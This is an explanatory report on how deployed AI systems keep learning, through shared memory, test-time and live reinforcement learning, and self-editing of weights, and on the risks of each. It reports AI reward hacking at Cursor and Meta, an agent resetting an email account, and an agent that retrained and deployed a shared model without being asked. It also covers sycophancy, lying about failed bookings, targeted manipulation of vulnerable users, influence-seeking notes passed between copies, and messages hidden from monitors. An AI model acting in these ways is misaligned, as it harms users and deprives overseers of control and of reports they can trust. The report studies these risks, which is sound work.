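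*Agents of Chaos* is closer to real use but gives weaker evidence about memory. In February 2026, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts and a shared chat server. Shapira and colleagues report that unsafe practices spread between agents. They looked for examples of failures and did not measure how often failures happen, and their set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent.

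In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after checking twice it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. The causes were the missing tool and confusion over whose orders to follow, and an agent without lasting memory could have made the same mistake.

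### Values that favour their own spread

Cheating spread in Vaid's experiments although no agent was trying to spread it. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen considers what happens if an agent does try. Copies of one model can behave differently in different situations, and occasionally a copy may adopt a long-term aim that involves gaining influence. Unlike a copy that only wants to finish its task, this copy has a reason to write notes that persuade later copies to adopt its aim. Over many sessions, influence-seeking aims would therefore take up more of the shared memory than their initial rarity suggests, and many such aims are dangerous.

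Mallen's example is a model that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. In most sessions this has no important effect on what the model does. Occasionally it leaves a note urging later copies to care more, and eventually the concern grows strong enough to motivate sabotage. Tests before release would miss this because the aim was rare or absent then, and testers cannot recreate months of accumulated notes. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

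If an idea passes from one agent to another in a fraction *p* of meetings, it spreads only when each agent that holds it meets more than 1/*p* others. An idea that passes one time in four dies out unless each agent that holds it meets more than four others.

The nearest thing to a test of the claim that memory favours whatever spreads well is *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far ideas planted in one agent travelled. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Some ideas survived ten such meetings, though their content often faded. One idea about the supremacy of AI softened until it resembled the agents' ordinary instructions, yet agents kept passing it on as readily as before. The experiment supports the claim, but the ideas often lost what had made them dangerous as they spread.

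Harmful ideas spread less well among agents than harmless ones, probably because each agent's fixed weights still reflect its training against harm. A short warning about self-spreading ideas protected agents almost completely. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful.

Their harmful ideas were blatant, though, such as AI dominance over humans. Concern for AI welfare was one of their harmless ideas, and it spread through most of the models they tested. Mallen's example involves the same concern, and the danger there comes from what a later copy does about it. The experiments also began with ideas that researchers had supplied and refined, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would produce one unprompted.

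For now, shared memory seems more likely to fill up with bad shortcuts than with ambitions. A shortcut spreads without anyone planning it because it helps the next agent immediately, while an ambition has to persist through many sessions in which it doesn't help with the task.

### Reading the notes

Persistent memory also gives overseers a written record of what the system has learned, which they never had with a frozen model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a monitor could read this record alongside the model's reasoning and actions. A filter could also check what an agent has kept, which is much less work than checking everything it has seen.

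There is some evidence that reading an agent's memory file works for detecting obvious problems. Papadopoulos and colleagues used this method to decide whether an agent had adopted a planted idea, because judging its conversations or questioning it afterwards gave noisier results.

Subtler problems are harder to detect. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether a model would abandon a correct answer, using the stored notes, the question or both. On a scale where 50 percent is random guessing and 100 percent is perfect, most scored below 70 percent. The note about Ana's view of input checks shows why. It is accurate and polite, so a reviewer would have no reason to remove it, but the way the model uses it on Thursday causes harm.

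Memory that people can read now may also become unreadable. Redwood Research warns that a model might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and that developers may prefer to store a model's internal signals directly if that works better than words. Choosing a monitor to read the memory is also difficult, because a second copy of the model may be persuaded by the notes if it can read them, and may lack the background to recognise a bad action if it can't.

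Labelling a bad entry is not enough to stop agents from copying it. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Deleting the entry should work better, but Vaid did not test this.

Because the weights are fixed, an overseer who suspects a note can ask the model the same question with and without it, and any consistent difference must come from the note. This takes little compute for one note and one question. But notes can also affect answers in combination, and ten notes, about the number in a typical PersistBench profile, have 1,024 possible combinations.

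## Changing the weights after release

Before release, example answers, automatic checks and paid raters provide the signal that marks some answers as better than others. After release, most questions arrive without a known correct answer, so a method that changes the weights needs another source for that signal. Test-time reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, and live reinforcement learning uses what users do. In 2026, researchers also got a model to edit its own weights directly, without training.

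### Learning from a majority vote

In test-time training, the system usually makes a few small updates to the model's weights before it answers a question, then discards them (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, 2026). This becomes continual learning only when the system keeps the updates, because otherwise the next question goes to the original model.

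In test-time reinforcement learning, the changes build up from one question to the next. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. For each question *x*, the model writes *K* answers, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ. The software finds the most common answer, *ŷ*, and treats it as correct. Each answer *y* then receives the reward

*r*(*y*) = 1 if *y* = *ŷ*, and 0 otherwise

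and the training procedure moves the weights, θ, in the direction

∇*J*(θ) = E[*r*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y*, and ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. E is the average over the answers the model writes. An answer with reward 1 therefore moves the weights towards producing it again, while an answer with reward 0 leaves them unchanged. In practice, Khattar and colleagues used an update rule that compares each reward with the average for the same question, so outvoted answers also become less likely.

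The majority answer can be wrong. Suppose a user asks CodeBot how many days a sale lasts if it runs from 3 March to 17 March, including both dates. The answer is 15, but it is easy to subtract and get 14. CodeBot writes eight answers, and five are 14. The software treats 14 as correct, so the five wrong answers each get a reward of 1 and the three right answers get 0. The average reward is 0.625. Each wrong answer's reward is 0.375 above the average and each right answer's is 0.625 below it, so the update makes 14 more likely.

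If every such update multiplies the odds of 14 against 15 by 1.2, then after ten updates the odds are

5/3 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3

or about 10 to 1. The chance of a right answer has fallen from 37.5 percent to about 9 percent. Over the same ten updates, the average reward has risen from 0.63 to 0.91, so a developer who watched only the reward would think that CodeBot was improving.

Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the model starts with. Khattar and colleagues took 64 votes on each question. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60 percent of the time, the right answer wins a vote of that size about 93 percent of the time. If the model picks the right answer 40 percent of the time, that answer wins about 4 percent of the time.

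The method is more reliable on most mathematics problems because a model's wrong answers vary. An answer that appears in 30 percent of attempts will nearly always win if no other answer appears in more than 10 percent. This helps explain how the method can improve a model that is usually wrong. One model that Khattar and colleagues tested improved from 24 to 37.7 percent accuracy on competition problems without being given any correct answers.

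### What the votes did to refusals

Khattar and colleagues studied how this kind of training affects a model's safety. They used five openly released models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and normally ran 250 rounds of updates. They measured accuracy on mathematics competition problems and harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. The harmful requests came from three public test sets, and another model judged the answers.

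Training on mathematics alone usually had little effect on how often models complied with harmful requests. Across five models and three test sets, the rate changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, it fell from 35 to 5 percent.

A real product receives a mixture of requests. When Khattar and colleagues added 60 harmful requests for every 100 mathematics problems, harmful compliance fell in 13 of the 15 comparisons, stayed at 1 percent in one, and rose from 82 to 94 percent in the other. They conclude that the training strengthens whichever response already dominates. The response a model gives most often, whether refusal or compliance, wins the vote and earns the reward.

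Their figures fit this rule only loosely. Three models initially complied with most of the requests in one test set. Qwen 1.5B's compliance rose from 82 to 94 percent, as the rule predicts, but Llama 8B's fell from 90 to 88 percent, and Qwen 0.5B's fell from 74 percent to zero.

The way the software counts votes probably explains the difference. It compares only the ends of the answers, and Khattar and colleagues observe that refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Suppose that 47 of 64 answers comply, each with its own ending, and 17 refuse in identical words. The refusal wins by 17 votes to 1. The method rewards the ending repeated most often, even if another kind of behaviour is more common, and this happened to protect refusals. If a developer improved the counting by grouping answers with the same meaning, the 47 compliant answers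 would win, and the training would reward compliance.

The mixed training also damaged mathematical ability. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After mathematics only | After mixed requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
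| Llama 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

Two of the Llama models ended below their starting accuracy with every set, even though the researchers had lengthened the mixed runs to 350 rounds so that the models would see as many mathematics problems as before. The smallest Llama model often wrote that a problem was a classic one and the answer was 0. A stock phrase like this easily collects votes because it is the same every time.

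In the experiment most relevant to ordinary products, the researchers mixed 50 harmless prompts, which asked the model to follow everyday instructions, into the mathematics problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all three models with reported results (Qwen 0.5B, Llama 3B and Llama 8B). The researchers suggest that the training rewarded following instructions in general, which made the models more likely to follow harmful ones too. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Antonelli and colleagues also found that test-time training can weaken refusals.

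All five models are far smaller than those behind leading chatbots, and larger models may retain their refusals better. But the harmless prompts were like those most users send routinely, so a developer could not avoid this problem just by blocking malicious users.

### Learning from users at Cursor

Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, trains its models on users' reactions. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and keep typing. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a huge number of these reactions.

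Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. Training on this reward teaches the model to stay silent when its guess is poor, and nobody has to build a separate filter. The reward that Cursor really uses also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further edits it might lead to.

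This method works best with short update cycles, because the formula for ∇*J* averages over answers from the current model. Once an update has changed the weights, suggestions from the previous version are a less reliable guide to the next step. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users to get data for the next one. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took between an hour and a half and two hours. A company that adopts live reinforcement learning has a technical reason, as well as a commercial one, to cut the deployment lag as far as it can.

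The resulting Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while being interrupted less often.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the full cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

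1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training procedure uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

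The whole process takes about five hours. To measure the benefit, Cursor gave some users the old version of Composer 1.5 and others the new one. With the new version, 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits stayed in the users' code, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These improvements are modest, and the first two measure the kind of reaction that Cursor trains on, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

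### How Composer earned rewards without doing the work

Reward hacking soon appeared, and Cursor described two cases. In one, the problem involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests Composer has to write to read a file or run a command. If the format was wrong, Cursor's software left the whole example out of the training data. Composer then began to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

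This can happen without any planning. Suppose CodeBot succeeds at some kind of task one time in five, and the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A real attempt then gets −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. Broken tool calls are left out of the training data, so training doesn't penalize them. Each update shifts some probability from real attempts to broken calls, until CodeBot rarely makes a real attempt. Cursor fixed this problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

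In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it could avoid a bad score by not editing. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward had no point past which more questions would lower the score, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

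Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but in real use programmers want their code to work, so each attempt at hacking "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument has some merit. Programmers will soon notice when a model doesn't do what they asked, and Cursor found and fixed both faults.

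The argument depends on users recognising bad work and caring enough to react. It is weaker for faults that don't annoy anybody, such as a security hole that nobody discovers for a year or flattery that people enjoy. Even with the clarifying questions, Cursor says it discovered the problem by monitoring the editing rate, so the discovery depended on somebody measuring that particular number.

Cursor expects its feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs. Users now usually react within an hour of an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer reactions, but users will be judging a finished piece of work each time. That should make the signal clearer, and it might lengthen the training cycle. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and kinds of work. Training on one organisation's interactions would weaken the protection that comes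 from pooling everyone's feedback.

### Editing weights without training

Cursor needs billions of tokens and a large engineering system for each update. Fan, He and colleagues used much less to change a model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). They let an openly released model with 27 billion weights edit those weights by writing code. Their software blocked ordinary training methods.

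A session begins with a report on how the model did on a set of practice math problems. In each turn the model can run code that reads or changes the weights, answer practice problems with and without its edit, or inspect its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Each session allows at most 20 rounds of running the model and 200 pieces of code. In the most successful set-up, the software then tests the edit on problems the model couldn't use during the session, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

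In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted it in three. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. Another raised it by 4 points. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

The edits themselves were small. One from an earlier set-up took a weight matrix *W* and replaced it with

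*W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*

where *u* is a direction in the hidden states that separated answers that ran on too long from answers that finished. The formula weakens by 5 percent what the matrix writes along that direction, and leaves everything else alone. The model applied it to two matrices in one of its 64 layers and gained 1.1 points. The best edit was simpler still. It added 0.5 to one kind of setting throughout the model.

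Many of the model's failures happened because it repeated itself until it reached the 16,384-token limit. On one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The edits helped it stop and give answers that it could often already work out, so these gains don't mean that it taught itself mathematics. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not show one improvement building on another.

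Smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. Four sizes of one model family are weak evidence of a general trend, but they suggest that models with many more than 27 billion weights might do better.

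A second experiment matters more for safety. The researchers took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. They then gave the undamaged model only this copy and the information that some values were corrupt. The model traced the fault to the right matrix, capped the extreme values, and restored the copy's accuracy to 33 percent, while the original scored 58.5 percent. It had tested its repair only on written mathematics, but the copy's accuracy on six sets of image problems also rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent.

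The unexpected effect was welcome here, but it shows that an edit chosen for its effect on one kind of task can greatly change performance on others that nobody tested during the editing. An edit could also change what a model refuses to do, and a mathematics test wouldn't reveal it. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety as well as skill, and having a person approve it before use.

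### An agent that replaced its own model

People can approve a change to the weights only if they know about it. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that a coding agent had retrained a model without being asked to.

The experiment imitated a company that runs two copies of an open-weight model on its own computers. One copy powered an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. The other powered a coding agent that maintained the application. Both copies loaded their weights from the same file. At first the application got every kelp query wrong, because no model could have seen the language in training.

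Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the application handle their queries. The instructions did not mention training. The agent traced the wrong answers to the shared model, retrained it on kelp and replaced the old version with the new one. Every new session of the agent then also ran on the retrained model.

The retraining had effects that the task did not require. In one experiment, the updated model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the source. In another, it stopped refusing something it had previously learned to refuse. Both changes reached every service that used the shared weights.

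Irregular made the update possible by giving the agent the weights, the training tools and permission to put a new model into service. Agents were less likely to propose fine-tuning when the application's code offered an obvious fix, and they completed the whole update less often than they proposed it. The experiment shows that an agent can fine-tune and deploy a model during routine work, but it did not measure how often this happens in real companies.

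Even so, the finding matters for the old limits on frozen models. Retraining used to require a person who knew how and had decided it was worth the trouble. An agent with the right tools can decide to retrain the model while fixing a bug, and the people who asked for the fix may still believe they are using the model they installed.

### No leading general-purpose model yet

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025), the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. This still appears to have been true in November 2026, when Fan and colleagues wrote that a language model "is trained once and frozen" and presented their self-editing model as a departure from normal practice.

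The leading companies were instead releasing new versions faster. Issue #345 of the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) linked to reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The short gap doesn't show that the newer version had learned from users.

Users' reactions affect how OpenAI judges its models. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース13選* (2026), a Japanese news roundup, OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Sol on questions from conversations in which users had pointed out a factual error. The share of answers with errors fell from 11.4 to 7.7 percent. OpenAI cautioned that these questions are harder than those in normal use. Testing a model on users' complaints is different from training it on them, but the same complaints could be used for either.

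Many smaller companies are trying to go further. Gradient Flow, in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, counts more than 20 start-ups that depend on some form of continual learning. The count includes systems that learn through memory or by revising their own instructions. The Chinese company Mind Lab wants to make training a model as simple as using one, according to 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026).

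Advertising can leave unclear where a product stores what it learns. SpaceXAI presents its Team Bots as shared agents that learn from their team, but they could do this with a shared file of notes, without any change to their weights.

MetaClaw, a system from four American universities, combines both approaches, according to the technology news site The Decoder. When an agent fails at a task, MetaClaw immediately adds a rule to the agent's instructions. It changes the weights later, through reinforcement learning, while the user is away. It monitors the user's calendar, keyboard activity and sleeping hours to decide when to do this. In tests, it brought a weaker model close to the level of a much stronger one.

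### Forgetting, separate copies and scarce data

Catastrophic forgetting remains the main technical obstacle. The AI Corner's newsletter article *The Learning Layer You Actually Own* calls it unsolved, and the Llama models that lost mathematical ability during mixed training show how quickly new training can damage an existing skill. Cursor can catch such damage because a benchmark can cover much of Composer's one main job. People use a general-purpose model for many tasks, such as writing letters, reading contracts and preparing for exams, so a developer would need far more tests after every update to be confident that no skill had got worse.

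Cost is another obstacle to giving each user separate weights. Wilf-Townsend points out that there could then be at least as many models as users. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would take up about 54 million gigabytes. The company would also lose the savings from sharing weights across users.

Engineers can avoid most of this cost by storing only the difference between a user's model and the shared one. Suppose a weight matrix *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. A personal change to it can take the form *AB*, where *A* has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and *B* has 8 rows and 5,000 columns. Together they contain 80,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many. For an input *v*,

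(*W* + *AB*)*v* = *Wv* + *A*(*Bv*)

so a server can work out *Wv* for many users at once and add each person's small correction separately. This form can't express every possible change, and the corrections still take some extra computation. But large changes in behaviour may not need many numbers. The best edit that Fan and colleagues report could be written in one line.

For live reinforcement learning, a shortage of data may hold back personal models for longer than the price of storage does. Jackson and colleagues found users' reactions so noisy that Composer needs large batches of them to improve, and Cursor collects billions of tokens for each cycle. If one update needs a billion tokens and Ana produces a million each working day, she would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to supply enough. A company with 1,000 programmers like her would produce that much in a day.

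## Manipulation learned from users' feedback

A model that learns from users' reactions can earn more reward by becoming more useful, or by influencing users to react better to answers that are no more useful. Some forms of this influence are manipulation.

### A lonely user

Manipulation means influencing people by exploiting their weaknesses or hiding what matters. Persuasion instead offers reasons that the listener can check and reject. Sycophancy may be just politeness, but it becomes manipulation when the flattery steers somebody's decision. Personalisation is any adaptation to one person, and it is often harmless, as when a tutor uses football scores to explain fractions to a child who loves football. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, calls adaptation manipulation when it serves to influence people against their interests or without regard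 to them.

Suppose Tom has moved to a city where he knows nobody, and he talks to a chatbot most evenings. Its developer rewards long conversations. After some weeks, the system learns that Tom talks for longer when its tone is warm. Tom enjoys the warmth and would ask for it, so this is personalisation. Then the system learns that he stays another half hour if it sounds disappointed when he says good night. The disappointment gives Tom no reason to stay. It works because he is lonely, and it would probably stop working if he knew that training had selected it because it lengthened his chats. This is manipulation, even if nobody at the company intended it and each sentence looks innocent. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists steering users towards prolonged or repeated interaction among the manipulative patterns found in chatbots.

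The warm tone is harder to judge. If Tom stops phoning his sister because the chatbot is easier company, the warmth has harmed him without deceiving him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates process from outcome, measuring both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The warm chatbot could therefore do harm through an acceptable process, while the disappointed chatbot uses a bad process even on evenings when Tom ignores it and goes to bed. A reviewer who reads a single transcript may be unable to tell the two apart, because they differ partly in what the training rewarded.

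### Why reactions reward influence

The average reward for an answer can be written as

*R* = P(good reaction | answer, user)

where "user" stands for everything about the person that affects the reaction, including mood, knowledge and wishes. An answer can get a high *R* by solving the person's problem, or by exploiting a mood or a gap in their knowledge. If both raise *R* by the same amount, training reinforces both equally.

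People don't always react well to what is good for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list several reasons. People like to hear that they are right, they rate an answer before they see its consequences, and they can't see everything the system did. Some may also give misleading feedback on purpose.

Suppose a chatbot tries to book Tom a flight and the booking fails. The chatbot has a 20 percent chance of a thumbs up if it admits the failure and an 80 percent chance if it falsely confirms the booking, because Tom can't see the error message. He won't find out until he gets to the airport, weeks after giving his rating, so training on the ratings favours lying.

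### Finding out what works on whom

Learning about one person from that person's behaviour alone is slow. Suppose Tom keeps talking after 50 percent of neutral goodbyes and 70 percent of disappointed ones. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 90 evenings with each tone, or half a year in all. A company with a million users can collect that many goodbyes within minutes, but the pooled result shows only which tone works on people in general.

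A short deployment lag matters because many of users' weaknesses are temporary. If a model is updated every six months, a version that has learned from Tom's loneliness may reach him after he has made friends. With updates every five hours, that version reaches him the next evening, and its effect on him helps train the one after it.

A pooled model can also learn which tactics work on which kinds of people, if the conversation or a stored profile reveals what kind of person the user is. For example, a tactic might raise the chance of a thumbs up from 50 to 90 percent among the 2 percent of users who are susceptible, but lower that chance from 50 to 10 percent among everyone else.

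| Who meets the tactic | Average share of thumbs up |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 50.0% |
| Everybody | 11.6% |
| Only susceptible users | 50.8% |

Training would quickly remove a tactic that the model used on everybody, but would slightly favour the targeted version. Pooling feedback is therefore a weaker protection than it first appears, because the model can still learn about people who write like Tom, even if it can't learn about Tom in particular.

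### The experiment of 2024

Williams and colleagues tested whether this happens. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly released model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their scenarios. Each round of the experiment had three steps.

1. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, which also rated its answers from 1 to 10.
2. The software took the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
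3. A training method that needs only separate good and bad examples adjusted the weights, and the new model began the next round.

This is the same loop as live reinforcement learning, but with software simulating the users. The researchers built four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in total.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for something harmful, such as drinking or theft | To encourage it |
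| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the dangers, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | A user reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

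Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and gave advice on avoiding detection. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion weights, also became much more harmful under the same training.

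At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so the researchers next mixed users who rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit with users who rewarded good advice. Short profiles, much like the notes that products with memory keep, described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent. Even when the first group made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and to advise the other users properly.

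The word "gullible" may have made exploitable users too easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues and made half of the users exploitable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to exploit people who liked red and treat people who liked blue well, and it learned this faster than with the word "gullible". In another version, the openings were identical, so the model could identify an exploitable user only by talking to them. With these weaker cues, it also harmed users outside the target group, behaving harmfully in 20 percent of conversations with them and 75 percent of those with exploitable users.

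### Tests that missed it and remedies that failed

Two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language often showed no change after this training, even in models trained only on feedback from exploitable users. The therapy model trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored the same as the original model. General tests rarely contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, though here the trigger came from ordinary training.

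They tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the training data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those scores would have believed the remedy had worked.

The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter missed these remarks because they look like ordinary advice. In the therapy setting, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones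 that remained.

The researchers also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for openly hostile plans would have found few. This doesn't establish that the model believed these justifications, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The experiment's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting the risky choice always turned out pleasantly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the targeting result requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. But those users' feedback must be consistent enough for training to pick up, and simulated users are probably more consistent than real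 ones.

### What real users reward

Unlike Williams and colleagues, Meta had real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. The researchers trained a second model to predict the hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot's model on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

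| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell too. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses most likely to involve somebody like Tom. Han and colleagues did not look for manipulation, but they found reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every message. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. As with Composer's needless clarifying questions at Cursor, the fault came from a detail of the reward. A reward for long conversations would have taught the model to prolong them instead.

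People also seem to like some of the behaviour that worries researchers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two models trained on the earlier ratings, and that training had made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. But a model tuned to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one tuned to everyone's. Simulated users in a repeat of the experiment ranked the models in roughly the same order but predicted individual judgements poorly. This is some support for using simulated users to study broad tendencies, but a reason to doubt their predictions about which people will be swayed by which behaviour.

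People prefer agreement less strongly than these results might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of people's choices between pairs of answers. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8 percent. The rest were ties. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made unsound moral claims, the gap in favour of agreement grew to 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but in a collection designed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. How a company gathers feedback therefore affects whether the feedback rewards flattery.

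El and Zou (2025) extend the finding of Williams and colleagues beyond conversations with a chatbot's own users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, one model misrepresented products in 0.9 percent of its sales pitches before training and 1.4 percent afterwards. The other model's rate of disinformation on social media fell. In the one check with real people, participants chose the trained model's pitches 56 percent of the time, so what it had learned from simulated customers carried over to humans.

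### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a real product resulted from a single update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked good separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

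OpenAI had tested the new version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it released the version anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the version won its trial partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the version was too eager to keep conversations going.

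Users began to complain at once. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasted a few days reached many people.

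The model was sycophantic towards everybody, and there is no evidence that it had learned to target vulnerable people. But the episode confirms with real users that feedback can push a model towards pleasing people at their expense, and that the resulting model will pass a trial that measures only what people like. A faster cycle with the same reward would have made the problem worse, because the trial users gave the same signal as the training data.

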